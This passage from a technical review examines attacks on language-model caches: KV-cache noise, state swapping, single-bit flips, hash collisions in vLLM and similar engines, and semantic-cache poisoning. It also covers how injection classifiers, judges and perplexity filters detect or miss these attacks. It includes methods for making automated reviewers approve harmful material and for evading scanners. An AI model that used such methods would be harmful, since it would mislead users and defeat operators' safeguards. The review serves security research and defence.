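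The experimental check doesn't establish the claim. In the first of its three cases, a corruption of size 6.16 gave a limit of 7.4, and the logits changed by 0.14. In the other two, the recorded size of the corruption is zero, so the logits shouldn't have changed, yet they changed by 0.14 and 0.13. Hossain and colleagues count all three cases as support for the limit. Since the logits changed by about the same amount with and without a recorded corruption, something else may have caused the change.

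The evidence that corrupted keys harm performance is better. On SST-2, which tests whether a model can classify sentences as positive or negative, noise with a standard deviation of 1 in a single layer lowered accuracy from 91% to 88%, and noise with a standard deviation of 5 lowered it to 69.5%. On SQuAD, the score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 77 to 65 at the lower noise level and to 7 at the higher. Both levels are far above the range of 0.01 to 0.2 given in the paper's set-up. Setting half the keys to zero lowered the score by one point on SST-2 and 14 points on SQuAD.

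The paper names GPT-2 Medium, LLaMA-2 7B and Gemma-7B as its main models but doesn't specify which one produced these figures. Its test of different noise strengths added noise to the weights of DistilBERT, a small model that processes its whole input at once and doesn't generate text, so the results are weak evidence about a KV cache. Tests on AI agents found no effect, but one of the agents solved none of its tasks even without an attack, so an attack couldn't have lowered its success rate.

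The reported effects are all damage to the model's output. One version of the method adjusts the cached keys to favour a chosen next token, but the paper doesn't report how often the model then produces that token.

### Replacing part of the cache with another topic

An attacker can do more with states computed from real text than with noise. *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?* (Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan, 2025) describes *History Swapping*, an attack in which the attacker can read and write the cache, either in storage or while it moves between pieces of hardware. The researchers asked a model to explain how to extract espresso. Partway through the answer, they replaced the most recent part of its cache with states from a text about the life cycle of a star.

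The researchers tested four Qwen 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They varied the length of the answer, when the swap took place, the share of the cache replaced (25%, 50% or 75%) and the layers affected. To detect a change of topic, they compared short stretches of the output with texts about coffee and stars. The topic changed in 64 of 324 configurations, or about 20%.

All 64 topic changes came from swaps that covered every layer. The paper's list of settings implies that there were 108 such swaps, a success rate of about 59%. Swaps limited to the first or last quarter of the layers never changed the topic, though in one model a swap in the last quarter made a numbered list repeat items 6 to 8. Ganesh and colleagues did not test swaps that covered more than a quarter of the layers but fewer than all of them. Larger models were no more resistant, with 17 topic changes for the largest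 and 15 for the smallest.

In three runs with Qwen3-8B, only the share of the cache replaced was different:

- 25%: the model continued with coffee for a while, then switched to stars.
- 50%: it repeated patterns such as "1000" until it reached the length limit.
- 75%: it switched to stars at once, but ended with a table about espresso.

Oddly, only the middle setting broke the model. The paper doesn't mention repeated runs, so chance may explain part of the pattern. Position may also matter, because the published algorithm copies states from the beginning of the star text into much later positions without correcting the positions recorded in the keys.

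Ganesh and colleagues take the espresso table as a sign that the model plans the structure of its answer early. A simpler explanation is that the swap left the start of the cache unchanged, so the model could still attend to the original question.

The copied states probably also include those of the attacker's instruction, "Explain the lifecycle of a star", because the copied block starts at the beginning of that cache. If so, the model could attend to the instruction directly, just as it could attend to the hidden definition of "zorp". That would make *History Swapping* a borderline case under the clean-prompt test, even though the visible text doesn't change.

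The attack steers the model towards a topic, but Ganesh and colleagues tried it with only one pair of topics. They didn't test whether a swap could make the model state a particular falsehood about espresso.

### One bit that decides a label

The attacker in *CacheTrap* flips a single bit in a cached value, which is a much smaller change and has a more specific result. They must know which model the victim uses, but they don't need the victim's data or any knowledge of the task. The researchers chose the bit using their own copy of the model and 50 questions from a different dataset.

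They tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned to choose among fixed labels, such as the options in a science quiz. The five datasets had 21 labels in total, which made 105 combinations of model and label. The success rate, meaning the share of test inputs that received the attacker's label, was at or near 100% in almost all combinations and never fell below 93.8%.

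In this targeted misclassification, the same flip produces the same label for nearly every input, so the altered value seems to override the question completely rather than mislead the model about it. The tests required only a label, so it is unknown whether such a flip could also produce a chosen sentence.

### Faults in a block that many users share

A bit flip in *CacheTrap* affects one request. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, examine flips in the cached states of a system prompt, which are reused by many requests that begin with exactly the same prefix. These states match freshly computed ones only if nothing has changed them in memory. The attacker in their study is another customer on the same graphics processor, who can flip one bit but cannot read or change the model's weights, the serving code or the prompts.

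The cache stores each number in 16 bits, with one for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the rough size, and seven for the finer digits. In 2,400 trials with Qwen3-8B, Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped bits in each of the 16 positions at random places in the shared prompt's cached values. The flips changed between 20% and 92% of responses on average, depending on the position. For 13 of the 16 positions, the responses almost always stayed coherent. Flipping the highest exponent bit, which can multiply a number by 2¹²⁸, made them gibberish in 127 of 150 trials. Requests with a different system prompt were unaffected, and the effect on requests with the same prompt did not fade over the 100 later requests tested.

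These results suggest a less impressive explanation for the near-perfect rates in *CacheTrap*. The attack it describes favours bits that strongly affect a number's size. If flipping such a bit overwhelms everything else in the model, free text becomes gibberish, but a model that can only choose a label may choose the same one every time.

A changed answer can still be correct, so in a follow-up, *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) measured how often a flip made Qwen3-8B give a wrong answer to a question it normally answered correctly. The table shows the results for flipping the highest of the seven finer bits, which changes a number by a quarter to a half of its value. Flipping the sign bit gave very similar results.

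| Task | Correct answers that changed | Correct answers that became wrong | Share of changes that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (MBPP+) | 13% | 0.3% | 2% |
| Multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | 64% | 3.8% | 6% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.5% | 0.3% | 59% |

Over 10,000 requests to such a service, one flip would spoil roughly 30 to 380 answers, some of which would have gone wrong anyway. Even with no fault, grouping requests differently on the server made 1.5% of the multiple-choice answers wrong and changed 11% of the programming answers without making any of them wrong.

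The scoring also inflates the harm. Almost half of the wrong multiple-choice responses lacked a required closing tag, which a simple format check would catch. On the trivia questions, the scoring rejected "Tamar River" where the expected answer was "Tamar". From their own reading, Yamamoto and Matsuura put the harmful share on those questions at 47% instead of 59%.

Most of the harm occurred on questions that the model sometimes gets wrong anyway. On TriviaQA, such questions made up 11% of the test but accounted for all of the harm. When a system prompt forbade medical advice, the model refused a request as instructed but then made a medical claim with 11 of the 30 flips, though this happened on only two of 89 requests.

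The attacker cannot control which answers are wrong or what they contain, so this too is damage rather than steering, though it is hard to notice.

### Real and simulated faults

Researchers measured every rate above by changing the cache in software on their own systems. Of the four lines of work, only *CacheTrap* also involves a real hardware fault. Its 2025 version reports a repeatable bit flip in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000 card. For one model and dataset, it also lists 17 cache positions at which a simulated flip would force the chosen label at least 99% of the time. It gives no success rate for answers produced under a real fault. According to Yamamoto and Matsuura, the 2026 version confirms the whole attack with a physical flip on that card, which shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work.

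Nobody has yet demonstrated a complete attack on a shared system prompt. The attacker would have to find out that the prompt is in the cache, flip the right bit, and make the flip land in the right block. Yamamoto and Matsuura cite earlier work that demonstrated the first step. For the second, they cite flips of some of the relevant bits, but not the sign bit. The third step has not been demonstrated.

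The attack also needs a card with a particular type of memory, customers who share the card without hardware partitioning, and error correction that is off or fails to catch the flip. Researchers have not shown such faults on graphics processors with high-bandwidth memory, the type used in most large AI data centres. When Yamamoto and Matsuura reported the problem to vLLM in April 2026 and offered a patch, the maintainers declined it because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments.

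### Could the same attacker do worse?

The main objection to this research is that an attacker with so much access has better options. Someone who controls the serving software can read every prompt and rewrite every answer, so they have little reason to add noise to the keys. This is a strong objection to Malicious Token Injection, because Hossain and colleagues give a compromised server as a realistic setting for the attack.

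The objection is weaker if the attacker can reach only the cache. Ganesh and colleagues mention systems in which protected hardware sends the cache to a less trusted component, where an attacker could intercept it without accessing the weights. A malicious specialist in Brito and Baquero's multi-model system doesn't have to break into anything, because it sends its own cache.

Attackers who flip bits have no special privileges and instead exploit a weakness in the memory, so their attack should be compared with other uses of that weakness. Yamamoto and Matsuura cite work that used real faults in GPU memory to disable a model's safety training through its weights, and other work that used them to gain wider control of the system. For most attackers, either would be more useful than causing a few unpredictable errors.

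*CacheTrap* argues that, unlike changed weights, a flipped bit in a request's cache disappears when the request ends, and that checks on the weights and the input don't detect it. This helps an attacker stay hidden, but the attacker needs a new flip for every victim, and each flip has to happen after the model has processed the input and before it outputs the label.

A flip in a shared block avoids that drawback because it keeps affecting new requests. But the altered number stays in memory for as long as the server keeps the block. A finished block should never change, so the server could detect the flip by comparing the block with its original state. The flip goes unnoticed today because serving software doesn't make this comparison. So none of these attacks makes a change that both disappears soon and reaches many users.

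Yamamoto and Matsuura also argue that corrupted weights are easier to notice because they affect every request alike, but this does not hold for TFL, the weight attack that Wang and colleagues cite, which acts only on selected prompts.

In their follow-up, Yamamoto and Matsuura raised the severity score of their finding from 1.8 to 5.3 on a standard ten-point scale. Much of the increase comes from the possibility that a flip makes every response unreadable and the service unusable. Flips that leave the text coherent would score only 2.5.

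## Wrong cache entries served to a clean prompt

A cache can also give a user a wrong answer even when its entries are unaltered, because the lookup returns an entry from the attacker's request. *BlockJack* needs a hardware fault to cause this, but most attacks of this kind don't, because the lookup itself treats two different texts as equivalent.

A prefix cache often looks up stored keys and values by a hash of the text, and two different texts can have the same hash. A semantic cache stores finished answers and matches questions by meaning, so it treats different texts as equivalent by design.

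### The assumption behind exact-prefix reuse

The argument that exact-prefix reuse gives correct states assumes that the server compares the tokens themselves. vLLM and several other engines compare hashes instead. If a block of the attacker's text has the same hash as a block of the victim's prompt, the server loads the attacker's keys and values in place of the victim's. The victim's prompt is unchanged, but the model attends to states computed from a different text.

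The chain of hashes makes such a collision worse, because once one block collides, later blocks with the same tokens also match, and their stored states may be conditioned on the attacker's block.

Accidental collisions are very rare. The vLLM project's security advisory, which the Luxembourg security centre CIRCL republishes as *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025), estimates one per trillion requests for a cache of 50,000 messages, if the hash values are evenly spread. An attacker who can predict the hashes could cause collisions deliberately. According to *CVE-2025-25183 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), vLLM used Python's built-in hash function, and a change in Python 3.12 made its results more predictable.

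### Six attacks on serving software

*Cache Me, Catch You* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined ten software frameworks for running models or caching their answers. Seven have a prefix cache, and five of those (vLLM, AIBrix, LMDeploy, rtp-llm and TGI) used hashes that allowed collisions. SGLang avoids the problem for text because it finds shared prefixes in a tree of tokens instead of comparing hashes.

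The paper describes six attacks:

| Attack | Cache | Result |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt collision | Prefix | Other users' answers follow the attacker's instructions |
| Semantic poisoning | Semantic | Other users receive an answer stored for the attacker |
| Semantic poisoning with retrieval | Semantic | The same, in a system that adds documents to each question |
| Prompt collision | Prefix | An automated reviewer approves the attacker's material |
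| Block collision | Prefix | An automated reviewer overlooks part of the attacker's material |
| Image collision | Processed images | An automated reviewer judges a different image |

All six can change a model's answer, but only the attacks on other users leave the victim's prompt clean. In the attacks on automated reviewers, the prompt contains the harmful material, but the model is given cached states from something harmless in its place. In one demonstration, a model checking photos for dogs recognised the dog in a photo. After the cache had stored the result for a distorted, unrecognisable version of that photo, the model found no dog in the original. According to *PYSEC-2025-43* (2025), an entry in the open-source vulnerability database OSV, vLLM's hash covered an image's pixel data but not its width and height.

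Wu, Ying and colleagues tested the system prompt attack on Qwen2.5-7B, running on an old version of vLLM, using the published structure of the system prompt for xAI's chatbot, Grok. The planted block included a statement that a common software package had a new name, which could lead the model to recommend a malicious package. Finding the collision took about 30 minutes on two processor cores and cost about $0.05.

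The paper reports a 100% cache-hit rate for its prefix attacks, meaning that the server loaded the planted states every time. It demonstrates a harmful answer but doesn't report how often the attacks produce one. The attacker must know the system prompt and send the colliding text when the server doesn't already hold the correct entry. A popular system prompt is usually in the cache, but Wu, Ying and colleagues note that some chat services include the date in theirs, so the server needs new entries every day.

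### Fixes for hash collisions

Six projects confirmed the flaws that Wu, Ying and colleagues reported to them, and three (vLLM, AIBrix and GPTCache) had adopted fixes by publication. vLLM fixed the prefix flaw in version 0.7.2 and the image flaw in version 0.9.0. NVD's *CVE-2025-1953 Detail* describes the AIBrix flaw as difficult to exploit. This seems at odds with the researchers' estimate that an attack costs five cents, but that estimate may not apply to AIBrix because they ran their prefix attacks only on vLLM, which used a different hash function.

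vLLM first made its hashes unpredictable by adding a random value, then offered SHA-256 as an option from version 0.8.3, before making it the default. The stronger hash costs very little. In *Avoiding hash collisions in prefix cache*, a discussion on the project's forum, a developer measured 3.64 milliseconds for 50,000 tokens, compared with 0.83 for the old function. vLLM's documentation gave an extra cost of about 6 milliseconds for the same length, which is negligible beside a prefill that can take seconds.

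Exact-prefix reuse is therefore secure against this attack if the server compares the tokens themselves or uses a hash for which nobody can find collisions.

The compared tokens must also represent the whole input. SGLang represents an image as a token derived from a shortened hash, so two different images could get the same token. Its tree then treated the different inputs as identical. Commercial services may have similar weaknesses, but Wu, Ying and colleagues tested only open-source software on their own machines, and companies such as OpenAI and Google don't disclose how their caches compute hashes.

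### A similarity threshold in practice

A semantic cache compares the vectors of two questions by a similarity score, usually the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. If *f* is the embedding model that produces the vectors and *τ* the threshold, the cache can reuse the answer to question *p′* for question *p* when

$$\cos\big(f(p),f(p')\big)\ge\tau$$

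Suppose the threshold is 0.90 and a customer asks how to cancel a subscription. The store contains a paraphrase of this question, with a similarity of 0.94 and the correct answer. An attacker has also planted an unrelated entry, with a similarity of 0.91 and an answer that advertises a fraudulent website.

Both entries pass the threshold. The cache returns the closer one, so the customer gets the correct answer. If the genuine entry has expired, or nobody has asked the question before, the customer gets the attacker's answer. The language model doesn't process the question in either case.

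| Threshold | Genuine paraphrase (0.94) | Planted entry (0.91) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Reusable | Reusable |
| 0.92 | Reusable | Rejected |
| 0.95 | Rejected | Rejected |

A threshold of 0.92 separates these two entries, but another customer's paraphrase might score only 0.91, and the cache would miss a useful match. An attacker might also plant an entry that scores 0.95. Any threshold high enough to reject that entry would also reject the genuine paraphrase, and the operator would lose much of the saving from caching.

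*From Similarity to Vulnerability* explains the conflict by comparing embeddings with secure hashes. A secure hash changes completely when the text changes slightly, while an embedding is useful only because similar texts have similar vectors. The paper also derives a lower limit on the share of wrong matches. If *h* is the probability that the cache returns a stored answer and *g* is the share of questions for which that answer is right, then

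$$\Pr[\text{wrong}\mid\text{match}]\ge 1-\frac{g}{h}$$

If an answer is right for 5% of questions but the cache returns it for 8%, at least three eighths of the matches are wrong. This limit is correct but doesn't support the paper's broader claim that semantic caches are inherently vulnerable. If the cache returned the answer for only 4% of questions, the formula would give a negative number, which wouldn't show that any matches were wrong. The formula also doesn't model an attacker who chooses a question to cause a match. The experiments are better evidence for that danger.

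### Success rates on semantic caches

*From Similarity to Vulnerability* used 50 questions from a public dataset to test planted entries whose meaning differed from that of the victim's question. In *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead planted questions that resembled the target but contained extra material that determined the stored answer. They made 500 attempts for each case, with 1,000 other questions in the cache. Both studies used the open-source cache GPTCache and commercial cloud services.

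| System | Hit rate in *From Similarity to Vulnerability* | Targeted success rate of Wu, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPTCache | 83–87% | 78–98% |
| AWS | 78–81% | 76–87% |
| Azure | 87–88% | 85–91% |
| Alibaba | Not tested | 77–93% |

A hit means the victim's question retrieved the planted entry, while a targeted success also requires the answer to have the meaning the attacker chose. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* reports that, on GPTCache, the injected behaviour appeared in the answers to 77–81% of questions. This is slightly below the hit rate, possibly because the model sometimes refused the malicious instruction when the attacker first submitted it.

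These figures show that the attack works against the caching features of major cloud providers, but not how often it would work against a live application. Wu, Wang and colleagues simulated the other users and drew their questions from general-knowledge and search datasets. Customers of a single company ask much more similar questions, so the cache is more likely to hold a harmless entry that matches the victim's question more closely than the planted entry does. In their tests, the attack succeeded less often when the cache contained many questions very similar to the target.

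The attacker doesn't need to know the service's embedding model. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* prepared entries on one of four public embedding models and tested them on the others. Hit rates on the other models ranged from 50% to 87% and averaged 64%, compared with at least 92% on the model used to prepare the entries. The higher rates on AWS and Azure came from a search that let the attacker check candidates against the service, so they aren't success rates for single blind attempts.

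The paper also tested a semantic cache that stores keys and values instead of finished answers, and found hit rates of 80–86%. The attack therefore isn't limited to systems that return a stored answer without running the model. This kind of cache matches prompts approximately and reuses the model's internal states, so a wrong match gives the model states computed from another person's text.

In an agent, a wrong cache match can trigger an action. The paper describes a financial agent that sold 5,000 shares after its user asked about market news, because the cache returned a planted response containing the sell order. In a larger test with GPTCache, the tool selection rate fell from 93.2% to 8.7% under attack. The 8.7% is probably the share of cases in which the agent chose the correct tool, since the hit rate was 90.6%. The paper defines it as the share in which the agent chose the attacker's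 tool, which would mean the attack mostly failed.

### How wording and time affect the attack

A planted entry is more useful to an attacker if it works for many wordings of a question. Wu, Wang and colleagues had a language model write 20 variants of each of 20 target questions. Entries prepared without knowledge of the embedding model worked on 95.7% of the variants, while entries tuned to that model worked on 70.0%. The tuned entries matched the exact target more closely, which seems to have made them less effective on other wordings.

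*Cache Me, Catch You* tested the attack with questions from a customer-service dataset. The attacker wanted people who asked to cancel a subscription to receive advertising for a competitor. At GPTCache's default threshold of 0.8, planted entries answered 66% of 100 test questions on average and 72% at best. The paper's introduction gives 75%, which doesn't match its results. Harmless stored questions on the same subject had a higher hit rate.

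The studies found different effects from stricter thresholds. The hit rate in *Cache Me, Catch You* fell sharply above a threshold of 0.75, while success in the tests by Wu, Wang and colleagues stayed stable until the threshold exceeded 0.95. This is probably because Wu, Wang and colleagues aimed each entry at one known question, while the customer-service attack had to cover many wordings that the attacker hadn't seen. A stricter threshold may therefore protect people who phrase a question unusually but do little for those who use the expected wording.

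Retrieval can make false matches more likely. If the system adds the same documents to two different questions before comparing them, most of the text is identical. In *Cache Me, Catch You*, this raised the average similarity between planted and genuine questions from 0.77 to 0.83. The attack then needed 100 planted questions instead of 500 for a comparable hit rate. However, the researchers had also lowered the similarity threshold from 0.8 to 0.6, so retrieval may explain only part of the difference.

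A planted entry can do harm only while it stays in the cache. Alibaba's default lifetime is 10 seconds, and Wu, Wang and colleagues used the same setting for AWS and Azure. An attacker would have to keep replacing the entry, which produces more requests for an operator to notice. GPTCache instead removes the oldest entries when it reaches its limit, which is 1,000 entries by default, so a planted answer lasts longer on a quiet service than on a busy one.

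### Why a better hash doesn't help

Adding a secret value to the text makes a prefix cache's hashes unpredictable but affects embeddings much less, because two similar questions usually remain similar when the same string is added to both. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* found that this defense reduced the hit rate by at most 21 percentage points on GPTCache and 11 on the cache of keys and values. Giving each user a separate cache would stop attacks between users, but it would also prevent most reuse.

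The system can also check whether a stored answer fits the new question before returning it. Wu, Ying and colleagues used a small language model for this and reduced the average hit rate of planted entries from 66% to 27%. The GPTCache project has since accepted an optional filter of this kind. Wu, Wang and colleagues used a language model to measure how unlikely the stored answer was to follow the victim's question. Their check scored between 0.80 and 0.92 on F1, a measure that reaches 1 only if a detector finds every planted entry and raises no false alarms.

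Many of the test questions Wu, Wang and colleagues used had a single factual answer, which makes a wrong answer easier to detect. They acknowledge that their check may miss an answer that promotes an obscure brand when someone asks for the best virtual-reality headset, because that answer fits the question.

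## What text scanners can and cannot see

Checks on a semantic cache can catch a planted answer because the cache stores that answer as text. In the other attack families, the system mostly stores numbers or harmless text. A text-boundary scanner can't read the numbers, so it can only detect the attack in other text that passes through the system.

### Four kinds of scanner

A trained injection classifier is usually a small language model fine-tuned on examples of attacks and harmless prompts. It scores each piece of text, and the system blocks the text if the score passes a threshold. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the classifier processes each input before the main model does. The classifier has no access to the main model's output and keeps no record of earlier requests, so it cannot connect one user's wrong answer with text that another user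 sent an hour before.

A model-based judge is a general language model that the operator asks whether a text is malicious. It costs more to run than a small classifier, but the operator can also give it context, such as the task a stored response was meant to solve.

A perplexity filter measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of *n* tokens, the perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

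A perplexity filter can catch jumbled word fragments because they have a higher perplexity than ordinary sentences. It doesn't check what the text means, so a false statement written in fluent prose passes.

An output filter, which may be a classifier or a judge, checks the model's answer before the user sees it. Many filters look for harmful content, but a filter can also check whether the answer agrees with the documents in the prompt.

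### Recent test results

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared several scanners on 105,000 texts from 18 public datasets. The table shows how often the scanners flagged requests for harmful content, indirect injections (instructions hidden in material such as emails), and harmless text.

| Scanner | Harmful requests flagged | Indirect injections flagged | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
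| PromptGuard 2 (classifier) | 37% | 37% | 0.4% |
| LlamaGuard (general safety model) | 97% | 27% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as a judge | 86% | 7% | 4.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 (classifier) | 0% | 8% | 4.2% |

A fifth scanner, a classifier from the company Deepset, caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82% of harmless texts. PromptGuard 2 and LlamaGuard couldn't process attacks on agents that use tools, because their input format has no place for tool definitions.

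The judge's performance depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. In a separate test of four wordings, it caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, but the version that caught 93% also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset. The best version that Fomin considers usable caught 46% and flagged 3.5% of harmless texts. The judge was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, so a current model would probably do better.

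Fomin works for the security company Zenity and compares these scanners with his own detector, which reads the model's internal state, so he has some interest in text scanners doing badly. But other work also suggests that they perform poorly.

Shire and Kim tested for false alarms using 872 harmless prompts from public sources, on subjects such as security or how prompt injection works. A detector with an F1 score above 0.98 on the standard test still flagged about a third of these prompts. For three detectors they trained themselves, no threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of the harmless prompts.

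Training a scanner on more harmless examples that resemble attacks removed nearly all false alarms on prompts the researchers wrote themselves, but many remained on prompts from public sources. These prompts are deliberately difficult, so a scanner would flag a much smaller share of normal traffic.

When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than detected attacks. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day, and 100 of them contain indirect injections. At the rates in the table, ProtectAI v2 would catch 8 of the attacks and raise about 4,200 false alarms, while PromptGuard 2 would catch 37 and raise about 400. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) therefore argues for comparing detectors at a fixed, low false-alarm rate instead of by an overall score.

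These tests measure how well scanners recognise malicious text they can read, which is easier than detecting an attack that works through stored state. None of the tests included an attack of that kind.

### Where the malicious text appears

A scanner can inspect text at four points: the request that introduces the transient input, the text kept with the cache, the victim's prompt, and the answer. The table shows which of these contain malicious text in each family of attacks, meaning an instruction, a falsehood or an optimised string from the attacker.

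| Family | Introducing request | Text kept with the cache | Victim's prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated shared text | Yes, the prefix | No | No | Yes, the false answer |
| Discarded reasoning | Yes, the attacker's messages and the misleading reasoning | Yes, the wrong answer | Not in the user's question, but the loaded response has the wrong answer | Yes, the wrong answer |
| Input removed from the same conversation | No, only an altered image | No | No | Yes, the attacker's recommendation |
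| Direct alteration | No request needed | No | No | Sometimes, as a wrong label, another topic or garbled text |
| Wrong entry | Yes, the attacker's query or colliding text | Yes in a semantic cache; a prefix cache may keep no text | No | Yes, the attacker's answer or its effects |

A scanner that reads only what the victim types won't detect any of the five families of attacks. But in three of them, the attacker has to send text to the service first, and a scanner could detect the attack in that text.

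Catching the attack at that point helps only if the system also keeps the resulting states out of the shared cache. If the system runs the prefill, blocks the reply and leaves the cache entry in place, the attack can still succeed, because the attacker doesn't need the reply.

False alarms also do less harm if the scanner only decides whether to store a cache. Shire and Kim point out that a request blocked on arrival never reaches the model. If the scanner only prevents a harmless request's cache from being stored, the request still gets an answer, and the only drawback is that a later user may wait longer. An operator could therefore use a more sensitive threshold for storage than for blocking requests.

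In nearly every family of attacks, the answer contains something from the attacker, but it often looks ordinary. In the returns-policy example, a filter for harmful content would not flag "14 days". A filter that compared the answer with the FAQ passage would find the contradiction, because the passage still gives the limit as 30 days. That filter would need to process the passage from scratch, because if it loaded the contaminated cache, it might make the same mistake as the model it was checking.

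This comparison works less well for R2ECAP because the stored response in the prompt agrees with the wrong answer. The filter would have to compare the answer with the user's task instead. If the task is to write a sorting program, the operator could run the program and check the order of its output. If the task is a difficult science question, the judge would need to know the correct answer.

When an attacker uses altered images, the resulting recommendation may break one of the operator's rules. Dobre and colleagues report that the unaltered model normally refuses to recommend a stock, so a filter that blocks investment advice could stop "Buy GameStop stock". Few operators would have a rule against recommending a phone, though. The researchers detect successful attacks by searching for keywords, but an operator doesn't know which product the attacker has chosen and so doesn't know which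 keywords to search for.

Dobre and colleagues warn that defences which inspect or remove untrusted inputs can miss their attack. Text scanners can miss it because the attacker supplies no text. This reasoning is weaker for filters that read the model's answer.

### The 1% result for R2ECAP

Only Zhu and colleagues have directly measured a text scanner on attacks through a reused KV cache. They ran a ProtectAI classifier, fine-tuned from the small language model DeBERTa, on R2ECAP's saved responses. It flagged 1% of them, all answers to science questions in GPQA.

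From this, they conclude that the poisoning "cannot be detected in the plain-text form". That goes well beyond the evidence. They acknowledge in the limitations section that they used only one detector and scanned only the retained response, not the reasoning that came before it.

The classifier was also poorly suited to the task because it looks for injected instructions, while the retained response contains a wrong answer. The evaluator in the system Zhu and colleagues describe rejects responses that are malicious or misleading. The classifier doesn't check whether a response is misleading, so the experiment doesn't test the part of the defence that matters most here.

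Fomin's results are another reason to treat the 1% detection rate as weak evidence that the attack is unusually well hidden. ProtectAI v2 missed 92% of indirect injections in his test, even though the instructions were in the text it scanned. The comparison is approximate because Zhu and colleagues cite a 2023 release of the classifier and may have used an earlier version.

Even the few flags may be false alarms. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1% of R2ECAP responses, but it flagged 4.2% of harmless texts in Fomin's test. Zhu and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for harmless responses to the same questions, so the results don't show whether the classifier reacted to the attack or to something ordinary in the text.

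The number of flagged responses must also be very small. The paper doesn't give the number of responses the classifier scanned, but the three datasets contain 285 samples in total, and 1% of that is about three. That is too few to tell why all the flags were on GPQA. The classifier may be worse at judging code, since the other two datasets consist of programming tasks. In Shire and Kim's tests, one detector caught only 44% of attacks in the code category but nearly all in others.

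A scan of the discarded reasoning might have had a different result. In R2ECAP, the reasoning trace has to include an explicit statement that it is replacing one of the task's conditions. Someone who compared the trace with the original task could see the substitution, but the trace might still get past a classifier trained on injected instructions because it reads like an argument. Zhu and colleagues recommend a fuller inspection that would cover this trace. They note that it would add to the cost of moderation, but they didn't test it.

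Two tests would make the result more informative. One would give a capable judge the original task along with the retained response, and the other would scan the attacker's messages and the discarded reasoning. Both would need harmless conversations for comparison.

### Could a scanner catch HijackKV's prefix?

Zhang and colleagues make the stronger claim that "existing text-level defenses, sanitizers, or alignment mechanisms" cannot mitigate their attack, HijackKV, because it manipulates the model's internal states instead of the text. Their experiments don't test this claim. The defences they evaluate recalculate, remove or compress parts of the cache, and none scans for malicious text.

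The claim therefore rests on an argument, which is correct for the victim's prompt and the shared passage. Their text is the same whether or not the passage's cache is contaminated, so even a perfect text scanner must give the same result in both cases. But the argument doesn't apply to the attacker's request, which contains the prefix as text, or to the answer, which contains the attacker's falsehood.

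A scanner might be able to recognise the prefix. The search that produces it does not reward natural wording, so the result is probably a jumble of word fragments, which perplexity filters are designed to detect.

Whether the filter detects the prefix would depend on how much text it scores at once. Suppose a request has a 32-token prefix and 968 tokens of ordinary text, and that in the formula above each ordinary token adds 2.5 to the sum and each prefix token adds 10.

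| Text scored | Average per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text alone | 2.5 | 12 |
| The whole request | 2.74 | 15 |
| The prefix alone | 10 | about 22,000 |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an operator should score short stretches of text separately. The prefix barely changes the average score over the whole request, while a filter that scored 32 tokens at a time would find it easily.

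False alarms would still be a problem, because code, part numbers and unusual names can also be hard to predict, and the shared material that suits HijackKV includes code files. Shire and Kim cite Jain and colleagues, who tested perplexity filters and automatic paraphrasing and found that no single method protected against every kind of attack.

Catching the readable prefixes that Zhang and colleagues tried would require other scanners. An injection classifier should have a fair chance of catching the short instruction, and a judge might detect that the misinformation contradicts the passage after it. The optimised prefix worked far more often than these in the tests, but it may also be the easiest to recognise as unnatural.

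No one has reported measuring how many of Zhang and colleagues' optimised prefixes would get past a scanner that checks incoming requests. Their paper gives no detection rate for the attacker's request, and the ProtectAI result is for a different attack and a different inspection point.

A fairly simple experiment would run a perplexity filter, an injection classifier and a judge on the attack requests and on harmless requests that contain the same passages, then compare detection rates at the same low false-alarm rate. High detection rates would still apply only to prefixes that were not designed to evade these detectors. Fomin notes the same limit on his own tests and cites work in which attackers got past twelve published defences by adapting to them.

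## How long the influence lasts across unrelated text

An attack that gets past the scanners does more harm the longer the altered state keeps affecting answers. Several papers call their attacks persistent, but the word has four meanings in this research. The influence can last through unrelated tokens between the carrier text and the question. It can last through conversation turns, in which the model also writes replies. It can outlast its source, so the model still gives the attacker's answer when it can no longer attend to the transient input. And it can reach other users or later sessions because the altered state remains stored.

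An attack can last through a long conversation but still depend on the model having access to the image. Schlarmann and Hein's original images worked in conversations of more than 10,000 tokens, but they never worked when masked. The table shows what each experiment tested.

| Experiment | Unrelated tokens | Conversation turns | After removal of the source | Other users or sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
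| HijackKV with filler | Up to 2,048 | No | Yes | Simulated |
| Altered image, late masking | Up to 40,676 | Up to 100 | Only from the trigger question on | No |
| Altered image, early masking with compaction | Several thousand | Up to 8 | Yes, from the second turn on | No |
| *History Swapping* | The rest of one answer | No | Yes, one act of tampering | No |
| R2ECAP on related questions | No | No | Yes | Simulated, with a fixed store |
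| Bit flip in a shared block | No | No | Yes, one act of tampering | 100 later requests |

### HijackKV with filler text

Zhang and colleagues inserted unrelated filler after the contaminated passage and before the question. They used Llama-3.1-8B, 200 HotpotQA questions and their default setting. The success rates below are averages over the four ways of handling the cache. The accuracies come from runs without an attack.

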